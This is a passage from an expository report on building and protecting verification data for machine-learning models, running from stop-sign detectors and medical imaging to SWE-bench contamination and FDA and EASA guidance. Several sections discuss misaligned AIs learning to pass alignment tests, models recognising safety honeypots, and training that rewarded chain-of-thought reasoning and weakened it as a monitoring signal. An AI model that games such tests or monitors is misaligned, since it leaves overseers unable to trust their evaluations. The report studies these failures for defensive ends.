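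Another explanation is how people use scores. Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm, the Ladder, that gives a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides the small differences that the majority-vote attack depends on. In a simulation with 4,000 answers, the Ladder kept the public score close to the true one even when Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it. They point out that analysts who check only whether their latest model scores well above their previous best are in effect following the same rule.

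How much repeated testing reveals also depends on the number of possible answers. If a question has two, learning that one is wrong reveals the right one, but in ImageNet, which has 1,000, it rules out only one. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m possible answers the worst-case error is smaller by a factor of roughly √m (about 32 for ImageNet), as long as k is not too large compared with n.

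Later work supports the finding about rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a data set that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The article stresses that accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar data sets.

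It is less optimistic about language models. They are trained on large collections of web text, so nobody can be sure what a model saw before the test, and a worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar tasks. The article proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. The narrow repairs in the jailbreak experiment, where AI agents saw only their scores, are another reason for caution. The repairs could have been narrow because of contextual overfitting, adaptive overfitting or both, since the unseen benchmarks contained different kinds of questions. Testing on fresh questions from the original benchmarks would have distinguished the two.

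### Small sets of rare failures

The ImageNet and Kaggle results are good evidence about large tests that rank general-purpose models. Verifying that a failure class has been repaired differs in several ways, most of which make reusing the withheld data riskier.

A team may have only 300 images of stop signs in fog. In the worst case, the gain from random guessing depends on the ratio of scores (k) to images (n), so 30 scores on 300 images allow the same 10-point gain as 100 scores on 1,000. The question "Is there a stop sign?" also has only two answers, so the set lacks the protection that ImageNet gets from its 1,000 categories.

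Verification also depends on the detector's absolute miss rate, which is the figure that replicates worst. The team needs to know whether the detector misses at most 5% of signs, not just whether it is better than last month's. Suppose developers build 20 detectors that all truly miss 8% of foggy signs. Each has about a 3% chance of passing by missing 15 or fewer of the 300. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. Real detectors resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated attempts raise the risk of a false pass even if developers never adapt their detectors to the results. Using the scores to decide what to try next raises it further.

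Some medical contests have used small test sets. In a talk on model evaluation, Gaël Varoquaux describes a contest to identify autism from brain images, with €10,000 in incentives, in which analysts overfitted the public data. He also lists a schizophrenia contest with a test set of 120, for which Hoeffding's margin is 12 points even for a single model. ALERT's *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* suggests that methods for limiting adaptive reuse might also help in testing threat-recognition software for security screening.

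Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet experiment with a small set of rare failures, letting developers test against it for months and then collecting a second set in the same way. Until someone does, the simulations and the autism contest resemble this case more than ImageNet does. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, written for radiology, cites the reassuring Kaggle study but still recommends limiting the number of test runs or using a different part of the data each time.

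### Choosing with a test and training on it

Some ways of using a test's result damage the test's reliability much more than others. The essay with the French speakers gives a numerical example about AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning they have aims their makers did not intend. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned one. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail.

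Suppose the developers train 100 AIs, each with an idea chosen at random. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass. An AI that passes therefore has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of being aligned. This remains true if the developers discard each AI that fails and train another with a new random idea until one passes.

Now suppose they train the AI with a penalty for failing the test. The essay assumes that any misaligned AI that fails needs only a slight change to pass. Training will probably make that change without fixing the misalignment. All 100 AIs then pass, and the chance that a given AI is aligned is back to about 10%.

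Real development falls between these two cases. The essay acknowledges that developers rarely pick ideas at random and that they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but argues that this is still much closer to random selection than to training on the test. The results from ImageNet and Kaggle support that view for large tests, but the majority-vote attack shows that sufficiently thorough selection can ruin a test on its own. Careful selection also can't make up for a weak test, as the essay's 2% example showed.

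According to the published reply to the essay, training on the test is not always the worse choice. The argument uses Bayes' rule, as in the example of the 40 foggy images. Here, selection gives even odds: (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1. Training on the test reduces the first factor, the ratio of the two chances of passing, to about 1, but it might also raise the second, the odds before the test. It is the better choice if it raises the share of aligned AIs from 10% to more than 50%. The reply's suggestion is that this could happen if an AI cannot yet cheat on the test early in training and the good values it acquires at that stage persist. Nobody has shown that such a test exists for advanced AI, so the possibility is worth investigating but does not yet justify using up a good test.

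Cost can also give developers a reason to train on the test. Only 18% of AIs in the example pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. At the reply's hypothetical price of $10 billion per training run, few organisations would discard several AIs.

The 50% figure also depends on knowing that 10% of the ideas work. According to the reply, ideas from the same group of people tend to succeed or fail together, so each failure should lower the developers' confidence in the rest of the list. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. If the first AI passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first ten AIs fail and the eleventh passes, the probability that the eleventh is aligned is 19%.

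## Designing verification data that tests a whole failure class

Limiting the number of tests does not help if the withheld samples are nearly the same as the training samples. For example, a car's camera records several frames a second. If a team withholds a random tenth of the frames, nearly every withheld frame will have been taken a moment before or after a frame in the training data. A model that has memorised the training frame will usually get the withheld one right as well.

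*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes a subtler version of this problem in models that map the road around a car from its camera images. The makers of nuScenes, a standard data set of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, kept frames from the same drive together when they split the data into training and test sets. But the cars drove down the same streets many times, and about 85% of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. When the researchers split the data by location instead and retrained the models, the best camera-based model's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100.

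Models trained on the original division could even draw lane lines hidden behind trucks, presumably from memory. Training on four times as many frames raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames mostly helped the models memorise particular streets, which the original test could not distinguish from skill.

### Withholding whole groups

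The remedy is to group samples that share details a model could memorise, and to put each whole group into either the development data or the verification data. A group may be all the medical scans from one patient or hospital, all the driving images from one route or city, or all the language model test scenarios written from one template or generated by one program.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much the way data is split affects test accuracy. A brain scan is a stack of flat images, or slices. They trained three neural networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from single slices. They split the data either by slice at random, so that the same person could appear in both training and test data, or by person, so that each person's slices stayed together. Half the people in each disease data set were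 healthy, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS collection | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI collection | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI collection | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, one clinic | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
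| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, the researchers gave each person a random label, so the scans held no information about the right answer. The networks still scored about 95% when the data was split by slice, probably because they could recognise a person and recall that person's label. They had also learned nothing useful about Parkinson's disease, but a random split made them look excellent. Yagis and colleagues caution that their networks overfitted heavily and that better-trained networks might have shown a smaller gap.

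*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tests that explanation on brain-wave recordings. The researchers trained a classifier to tell people apart, without giving it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of whoever the classifier named, and this separated people with depression from the others perfectly. An ordinary diagnostic model had an AUC of 0.9996 when segments of recordings were split at random and 0.939 when they were split by person, so it had also learned signs of depression that hold for people it hadn't seen.

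Random splits don't always inflate scores this much. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), a study on recognising physical activities from motion sensors, a random split raised the score from 0.935 to 0.967 out of 1. *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype* reports an AUC of 0.92 when some patients were in both the training and test data, and 0.89 when none were. Only 14% of the patients overlapped, so a small effect is unsurprising. A team cannot tell how large the inflation is without trying the stricter split.

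The right group size depends on what will be new when the model is used. In one worked example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), keeping both eyes of a patient together lowers accuracy from 95.0% to 81.5%. In another, withholding whole medical centres lowers it from 93.0% to 76.7%, with individual centres ranging from 61% to 89%. A hospital buying the software is a new centre, so the second test is the relevant one. Likewise, a car that will drive in new cities needs a test on withheld cities. The mapping model that had scored 72.7 averaged 21.4 on such a test.

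Recordings can be grouped by operating condition instead of recording order. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) withholds whole operating conditions, each a combination of gas and liquid flow rates. Two recordings made at the same flow rates, even at different times in a session, are more alike than two made seconds apart at different flow rates.

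A classifier can also get answers right by recognising where the data came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal state, using 18 public collections of prompts. The AUC was 0.996 with a random split but fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole collection at a time. Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the collection was often enough to classify a prompt. Withholding whole collections follows the same idea as the new-domain tests in the study of automated researchers.

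### Defining the failure class

Group splits keep near-copies out of the verification data, but the team still has to decide what to include. For a known failure, this requires defining the class it belongs to.

The most practical way to define a failure class is by operating condition, such as "stop signs in fog". A team can write the condition down before testing, and anyone can collect more examples of it. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions for their stop-sign detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. With three or four levels each, these give 1,728 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. Collecting 300 images of each would take more than five million in total, so a team has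 to concentrate on the combinations that seem most dangerous.

The condition under which a model fails may not be the cause of the failure. In the earlier example with redness and outlines, the detector missed signs in fog because fog washes out the colour, so it would also miss a faded sign on a clear day. A class defined by cause would be "stop signs with little visible red", which includes the faded sign and excludes any foggy image where the red still shows. Establishing a cause takes experiments, such as changing one aspect of a scene at a time, as Fremont and colleagues did with cars. A definition by cause can also go out of date, because the retrained model may fail for a different reason.

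When a team has no theory of why a model fails, it can cluster the errors, sorting them into groups of similar inputs and looking for what each group shares. Hawkins and colleagues describe a simple case, a cluster of errors in bright sunlight. Clustering can reveal a failure class that nobody had listed, but a team that checks enough conditions will find some pattern by chance. It should therefore confirm the pattern on new samples before treating it as a class.

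A failure class can be defined too narrowly. If it covers only fog on the road where the car recorded the 40 failure samples, a detector that relies on that road's grey poles will pass. The class can also be too broad. Suppose the team tests "stop signs in poor visibility", and a tenth of the images show fog while the rest show rain or dusk. A detector that misses 18% of signs in fog and 1% in the other conditions has an overall miss rate of 2.7%, which meets the 5% limit even though the fault in fog remains. One safeguard is to test a narrow class alongside related ones, such as other roads and other causes of faded colour, and report the results for each separately.

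### How many samples a claim needs

If a model's true failure rate on a class is p, it gets n independent fresh samples all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A team that sees no misses in 300 fresh foggy images can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. In general,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, when there are no failures in n samples.

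The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The exact numbers are close to the rule:

| Failure rate to rule out | Fresh samples needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 40 images used for the repair can't support any claim, because the detector trained on them. Even if the detector missed nothing in 40 new images, that would only show that its miss rate is below about 7%.

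Requiring a perfect score also fails many good models. A detector that truly misses 0.5% of foggy signs is comfortably within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 images without a miss. A larger sample lets the team allow some misses. For the 5% limit, 300 images with up to eight misses support the claim at 95% confidence, and nine do not. (Fifteen misses would put the measured rate exactly at 5%, but the true rate could then easily be higher.)

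For rare failures, the number of test cases needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a language model refuses them all, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.6%. But this perfect result barely helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

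All these figures assume independent samples. Ten frames of one sign in one bank of fog are closer to one sample than to ten. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, whose formula *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of samples in a group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Take 300 foggy images from 30 drives, ten from each, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the images are worth about 55 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a bound of roughly 5.5% instead of 1%.

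Losses of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once the calculation allowed for shared passages. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound on the risk of error for a malaria detector working with degraded images of blood cells. Treating every cell as independent gave 5.4%, but that bound held in only 20% of repeated splits. Counting slides gave a valid bound, but it was about 27% because there were only about 30 slides. By the same reasoning, thousands of runs of Anthropic's honeypots for Claude Haiku 4.5 would provide little evidence about new scenarios, since the honeypots were variants of only three scenarios.

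### Reporting each class separately

An average over all the verification data can hide a class on which the model fails badly. When Fomin withheld each collection of prompts in turn, one classifier was right 82% of the time overall. On HarmBench, a collection of only harmful requests, it caught just 43%. HarmBench supplied 400 of about 105,000 prompts, so catching every one would have raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

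The results also varied with the language model behind the classifier. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in the data that AI agents process, the classifier detected 99% of attacks with one model and none with another. A good result on a failure class with one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will do well, and the team should retest every important class when the model changes.

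Each class needs its own sample size. If a team spreads 300 images evenly over ten classes and sees no misses, the 3/n rule lets it claim a miss rate below 1% for that mixture of classes, but only below about 10% for any one of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same use of the rule in drug safety, to put an upper bound on the rate of an unobserved side effect within an age group or sex.

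Testing many classes also gives more chances for a false pass. With 20 classes, a team that wants 95% confidence in all its bounds together can use 99.75% confidence for each. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 597 fresh samples per class, about twice as many as at 95% confidence.

### Difficult but realistic cases

AMLAS calls for verification data that differs in character from development data. Hawkins and colleagues want a team that looks for realistic ways to make the model fail and tests it "to breaking point". Paterson and colleagues call this an adversarial mindset. They say verification data need not be balanced or complete, and should contain a higher proportion of cases likely to cause trouble than normal use does.

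Difficult conditions often occur together, and ordinary data rarely includes the combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using high beams on a foggy, rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that experts know to be hard for human drivers or for earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If nobody can photograph a combination, they alter existing images to produce it.

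This makes the raw overall score meaningless as an estimate of performance in use. A team that knows how common each class is can calculate a better estimate by multiplying each class's failure rate by its share of real use and adding the results. If 2% of the stop signs a car encounters are in fog, a miss rate of 18% in fog and 1% in other conditions gives an overall miss rate of about 1.3%. The separate figure for fog still matters because fog is concentrated on particular days and in particular places, and there the miss rate is 18%.

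Testers keep an adversarial mindset after finding the first failures. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values and find unsafe predictions at three separate points. Each point may belong to a larger unsafe region that the spacing mostly missed, so they gather more data around it to find out which conditions are unsafe. These samples show where the model fails but not how often, because the testers chose them to look for failures. To estimate a failure rate, they need new random samples from the region they have found.

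A similar search can find the level of fog at which the detector stops meeting a requirement. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. They add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the verification images and record the score at each level. In their illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If the car will never meet fog that dense in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector meets the requirement. To make that argument, they need to know what a fog level of 0.5 looks like on a real road.

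### What a proof adds

Tests check only particular levels of fog, and a detector might work at 0.2 and 0.3 but fail at 0.24. Formal verification can rule this out by proving a property called local robustness. For a model f and one image x, it means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x.

A proof covers every altered image x′, however many there are. If no proof is possible, the method may produce a counterexample, an altered image on which the answer changes.

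The value of a robustness test depends heavily on how it measures the distance between an original image and an altered one. The simplest choice is to limit the change in each pixel, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network is robust to pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how it will perform in rain. In their guidance *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson likewise consider robustness to weather more meaningful for a car than robustness to image contrast. The tool in *DeepCert* (2021) therefore works with haze, blur and contrast, which can change an image a great deal without changing what it shows. The researchers demonstrated it on German traffic signs and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

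To see how this helps, consider a simple model of fog that blends every pixel with the same grey:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × grey.

A video frame contains about six million numbers, but only ε varies here. A proof would cover every level of this artificial fog from ε = 0 (no fog) to 0.3. It would not cover real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones, or signs outside the verification set. If the detector misses the sign in the clear image, local robustness only guarantees that it will also miss the sign in the foggy versions.

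Proofs can cover a whole class when the model has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Researchers proved that whole regions of its inputs contain no inconsistent alerts, and a separate tool found regions where the advice is always "weak left". The proofs available for image detectors are narrow because nobody can describe "all images of stop signs in fog" with a few physically meaningful numbers.

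### Failures nobody has thought of

Every method so far starts from a condition, a cause or an observed error. No data set deliberately tests a failure class that nobody has thought of. The 3/n rule does not help, because its bound applies only to the kinds of input in the sample. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this limitation well in a test of its own evaluation method. It found no false positives among 20 components and gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, but offers no guarantee for kinds of component outside the sample.

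Data collected at random from real use can include unknown failure classes. If a class makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one member. But one example may be hard to recognise as part of a class, and the model may happen to get it right. A verification set therefore benefits from having both a random part and a deliberately difficult part, with separate results for each.

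Independent collectors help because they make different assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using data from different hospitals, and separate teams or even organisations for development and verification where the risk is high. This makes it easier to keep the data from developers and brings in equipment, patients and habits that they may not have considered. The benefit is smaller if the collectors all follow the same instructions. Fomin similarly argues that withheld data sets understate the drop in performance in real use if they were produced by the same method as the training data.

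Open-ended search goes further because nobody has to name the failure first. The program that beat KataGo found the ring attack by playing to win, without being given a description of it. A failed search can also be good evidence of safety. Kaur imagines a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models produce the harm once in 1,000 prompts and safe models half as often. A failed search provides no evidence of safety if the search succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models.

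These success rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real rates for an unknown class. A search is also limited to the inputs it can produce. If a driving simulator has no hail, searching in it will not reveal that the detector fails in hail.

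## How verification data leaks and how organisations keep it apart

Leakage is any path by which information about verification data influences the model. Repeated scoring is one path, as discussed under adaptive reuse, but information can also leak before anyone runs a test. An engineer may open the verification folder by mistake. Developers may collect training data from web pages that contain the test. One program may generate both the training images and the test images, or someone may write training examples in the style of a test they have read about. A password on the folder would prevent only the engineer's mistake, so each path needs its own control.

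### Direct access

Suppose the 300 withheld images of stop signs in fog sit on a drive that the whole company can read. An engineer fixing a file-format problem opens a few dozen of them and notices that branches partly cover many of the signs. The next batch of training images contains a lot of branches, and nobody could later find out why, because no verification image was used in training.

Organisations can guard against this by having a team that does not build the model store the data, run the tests and log every access. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical scans, recommends a "firewall" between a company's assessment team and everyone else, especially the algorithm's developers. Only summary results cross the firewall. The log records who used the data, the test conditions and the summary result. The FDA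 compares this to clinical trials, where the people who can propose changes to a trial do not see its interim results.

An auditor can use a log to check afterwards whether the company had fixed its final model before testing it, and to see how many other versions the company tried on the same cases, including any whose results it never reported. The log can't stop anyone from looking at the data.

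Organisations also have to separate verification data early. In *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox When Developing AI*, Lenz and Baumhardt (2025) describe the informal research a company does to find out whether an idea works, often before it has decided to build a product. If researchers look through all the company's scans at that stage, none are left to withhold later. Lenz and Baumhardt, who specialise in device regulation, interpret the FDA's guidance to mean that the agency expects controls on data even then.

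### When a safeguard fails unnoticed

Organisations can also accidentally break the separation between verification data and training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a case from 2026. The CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It is a useful independent sign of the model's intentions only if training does not reward the model for making it look good. Technical errors at Anthropic exposed this reasoning to the scoring used in training more than once, and one error went unnoticed long enough to affect several models.

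Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, credits Anthropic for reporting the errors openly. It suggests that they happened because many groups were building parts of the training separately and nobody was responsible for checking all the parts. It describes this explanation as outside speculation.

The essay proposes two checks. One is to read a random sample of exactly what the scoring received. The other is to change only the signal that should be withheld. If the score changes, the signal was not withheld.

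Reading samples works well for common errors. If an error affects 5% of training episodes, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If it affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is only about 1%, so the automatic check works better for rare errors. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

Verification images can leak in the same way, although the signal withheld here was not a data set. A verification team that has set up a restricted drive should also try to open it from a developer's account.

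### Publication on the web

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 to measure how well language models can repair software. Each task is based on a reported problem that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see.

The tests were hidden from the model while it worked, but they had been on the public web since before the benchmark existed, along with the reports, the fixes and the projects' release notes.

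OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains how the company came to abandon the benchmark. One early sign of trouble was that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of the web framework Django and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

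OpenAI then searched for leaks systematically by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the details of each task and had 15 turns of conversation to draw out what the models had memorised. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the task. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini gave details of both the problem and the fix. For the strongest examples, another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

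This is solid evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much memorisation raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is close to the 6-percentage-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

Faults in the tasks made the leak worse. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality missing from the description, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests for three.

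A good programmer who had never seen the original fix would probably fail such a task, while a model that remembered the fix could pass it. So near the top of the scale, the benchmark rewarded exposure to the answers. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. (The 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited the ones that o3 found hard.)

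### Keeping a test off the web and out of training data

Keeping a test private is the most reliable way to prevent it from leaking through publication. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and now recommends tests that experts write privately, though it warns that these take a lot of resources. For tests that do go online, it advises their makers to protect the files with a password so that web crawlers can't read them, and model developers to filter their training data for *canary strings*.

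A canary string is a unique piece of text, usually a long random code, that a test's makers put in every file of the test. Developers search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if the string stays attached to the text and every developer does the search. It would have done little for SWE-bench Verified, because the original fixes were already on the projects' own pages without a canary string. To keep those fixes out of their training data, developers would have had to exclude the 12 projects altogether.

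Withheld sets can also leak through publication. If a car maker prints ten of its foggy test images in a safety report, it should remove those ten from the verification set. The same applies to test questions that appear in a research paper or conference talk.

### A shared source

Verification data can stay secret and still be too similar to the development data, because both came from the same source. Group splits address this for shared patients and streets by keeping all the data from each patient or street in the same set, but a shared data-generation program is harder to notice.

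Suppose a company has few photographs of fog, so it uses a program that adds artificial fog to clear images by blending in an even grey. Developers train the detector on 10,000 of these images, and the verification team uses the same program to make 300 new ones from different photographs. The detector learns to detect signs through even grey and misses only 1% of them in the verification images, but it misses 18% in real fog, which is less uniform. Although no verification images leaked, the detector was trained on the same artificial fog that made the test difficult.

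The safeguard is to collect verification data independently, in this case by using real photographs or at least a fog program written by different people. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), written with the Canadian and British regulators, asks companies to consider whether shared patients, sites or data acquisition methods make the test set dependent on the training set. In a draft from January 2025, the FDA also asks companies that use synthetic data to explain how they generated it and why it is suitable.

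Redwood Research similarly warns that a language model may learn to recognise safety tests if developers use the same process to write them and the training scenarios, and the results differ from real use.

Developers often start from a network that another company has trained. If nobody has documented the original training images, the verification team can't rule out that some of its own images were among them. Photographs taken after that company finished training the network avoid this problem.

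### Imitation of a known test

Developers can train for a test without having any of its contents. Anthropic did this with look-alike honeypots, and the automated researchers did it by copying a benchmark's format. Keeping the test on a locked drive or adding a canary string doesn't prevent this, because a published description is enough to produce an imitation.

Reviewing the training data before training starts can help. The reviewer has to know the withheld tests and should therefore belong to the verification team. A computer can search for copied sentences and nearly identical images. Recognising imitation takes human judgement, because two scenarios with no sentence in common may still share a plot, such as an AI that learns it will be replaced and finds compromising emails.

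The reviewer can also ask where the new examples came from. Scenarios that someone wrote after reading about the safety test deserve more suspicion than scenarios based on customers' complaints. If the examples are too close to a test, the organisation can leave them out, or it can keep them because they may be valuable for training and stop treating that test as evidence about the model.

### AMLAS: a log and a scale of independence

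AMLAS requires a verification log, which lets the reader of a safety case inspect the separation between development and verification. How independent the verifiers must be depends on how critical the component is. A company might let a colleague of the developers verify a component whose errors do little harm, while a high-risk component may need a separate team or organisation.

These requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow AMLAS. Each organisation also has to judge for itself how much independence is sufficient, and whether anyone else can check that judgement depends on the quality of the log. An entry such as "data stored securely" tells an outsider little. An outsider could reconstruct what happened from a log that lists everyone with access, the date the developers froze the model, and every test since then.

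### Medical devices: a few binding rules and much advice

In the United States, the binding rules on test data require less than the guidance recommends. According to the FDA's 2022 guidance, a regulation on software that analyses medical images requires companies to describe their test data and the test methods they fixed in advance. The test set must include enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each group. The firewall and the access log are only recommendations, and a company may use another approach that meets the regulation.

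The same guidance discourages companies from testing a retrained algorithm on cases they have used before. It recognises that medical data is hard to get, however, and recommends limits for companies that want to reuse some of it:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
- Use each case only a small, fixed number of times.
- Retire cases from equipment or scanning methods that hospitals no longer use.
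- Report results separately for cases used before and cases never used.

Drawing test cases at random reduces repetition a good deal. If a database holds 3,000 cases and each test uses 300, only about 30 of the cases in a second test will also have appeared in the first.

Reporting results separately for reused and new cases can reveal that an algorithm has adapted to the reused ones. Suppose it is right on 95% of 200 reused cases and 88% of 100 new ones. The gap of seven percentage points looks suspicious but could just about be chance, because its standard error is 3.6 points. The FDA acknowledges that results for such small groups are imprecise and treats them as an indication of tuning.

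Under the guidance, companies may also add cases that challenge doctors, such as small growths in the colon, but the FDA advises against choosing cases based on how the device performed on them. To test a repaired failure class within these limits, a team can define the class by a condition, such as the size of the growth, and collect new cases that meet it.

#### The FDA's current position on sequestered data

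Sequestering data means keeping it from the people who develop the model. A companion FDA guidance from 2022, which covers tests of detection software without a doctor involved, already recommends test data that is "independent and sequestered" from the development data.

The January 2025 draft extends this to AI-enabled devices in general. A company should tell FDA reviewers whether it has sequestered its test data from the model's developers and describe the controls that keep the data separate. The test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. The company should also process test data only as the finished device would in use. Removing blurred scans from the test set, for example, would raise the device's score without improving the device.

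The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA had made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Even the final version will be advice, but companies have good reason to follow it because it describes what FDA reviewers look for.

Separate FDA guidance covers devices that change after approval. A company can agree a plan with the FDA for future changes and then make them without a new application each time. The FDA published final, non-binding recommendations for such plans in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Lenz and Baumhardt, writing about the December 2024 version, explain that a plan should cover when the company will collect new data and remove old data. This matters for leakage because a device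 that changes every few months can quickly exhaust a fixed test set.

The FDA has so far only asked questions about generative AI, which produces text or images. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents a discussion paper from August 2026 that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, the paper lists contamination among the problems with public benchmarks. It also favours using human judges who are independent of both the device company and the model's developer to assess the answers, and would expect the same independence of a language model used as a judge.

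Innolitics welcomes the possibility of a common test set for all devices instead of a different one for each company. This would make devices easier to compare, but it would also give every company a reason to train for the same test, so somebody would have to keep the test data secret and replace it regularly.

### Aviation: checking the verification itself

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out in a concept paper what it expects of machine learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance.

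One step in it is called "data and learning verification of verification". After testing a model, the applicant has to check that the test data covered all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, that the data sets met their requirements, and that the tests covered every requirement for the component. A separate objective calls for quality assurance "with the required independence level".

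These checks are mainly about completeness, so a test set could pass them even if developers had looked through it. Another objective gives some protection against leakage by having applicants keep the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that processed them, under version control. An auditor can then reconstruct which images were in each set when the developers froze the model, and look for overlaps.

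EASA also considers models that applicants buy or download already trained. Applicants must still assemble their own test set. They may rely on the model's documentation for how it was trained, but if that is inadequate, they must meet the relevant objectives themselves.

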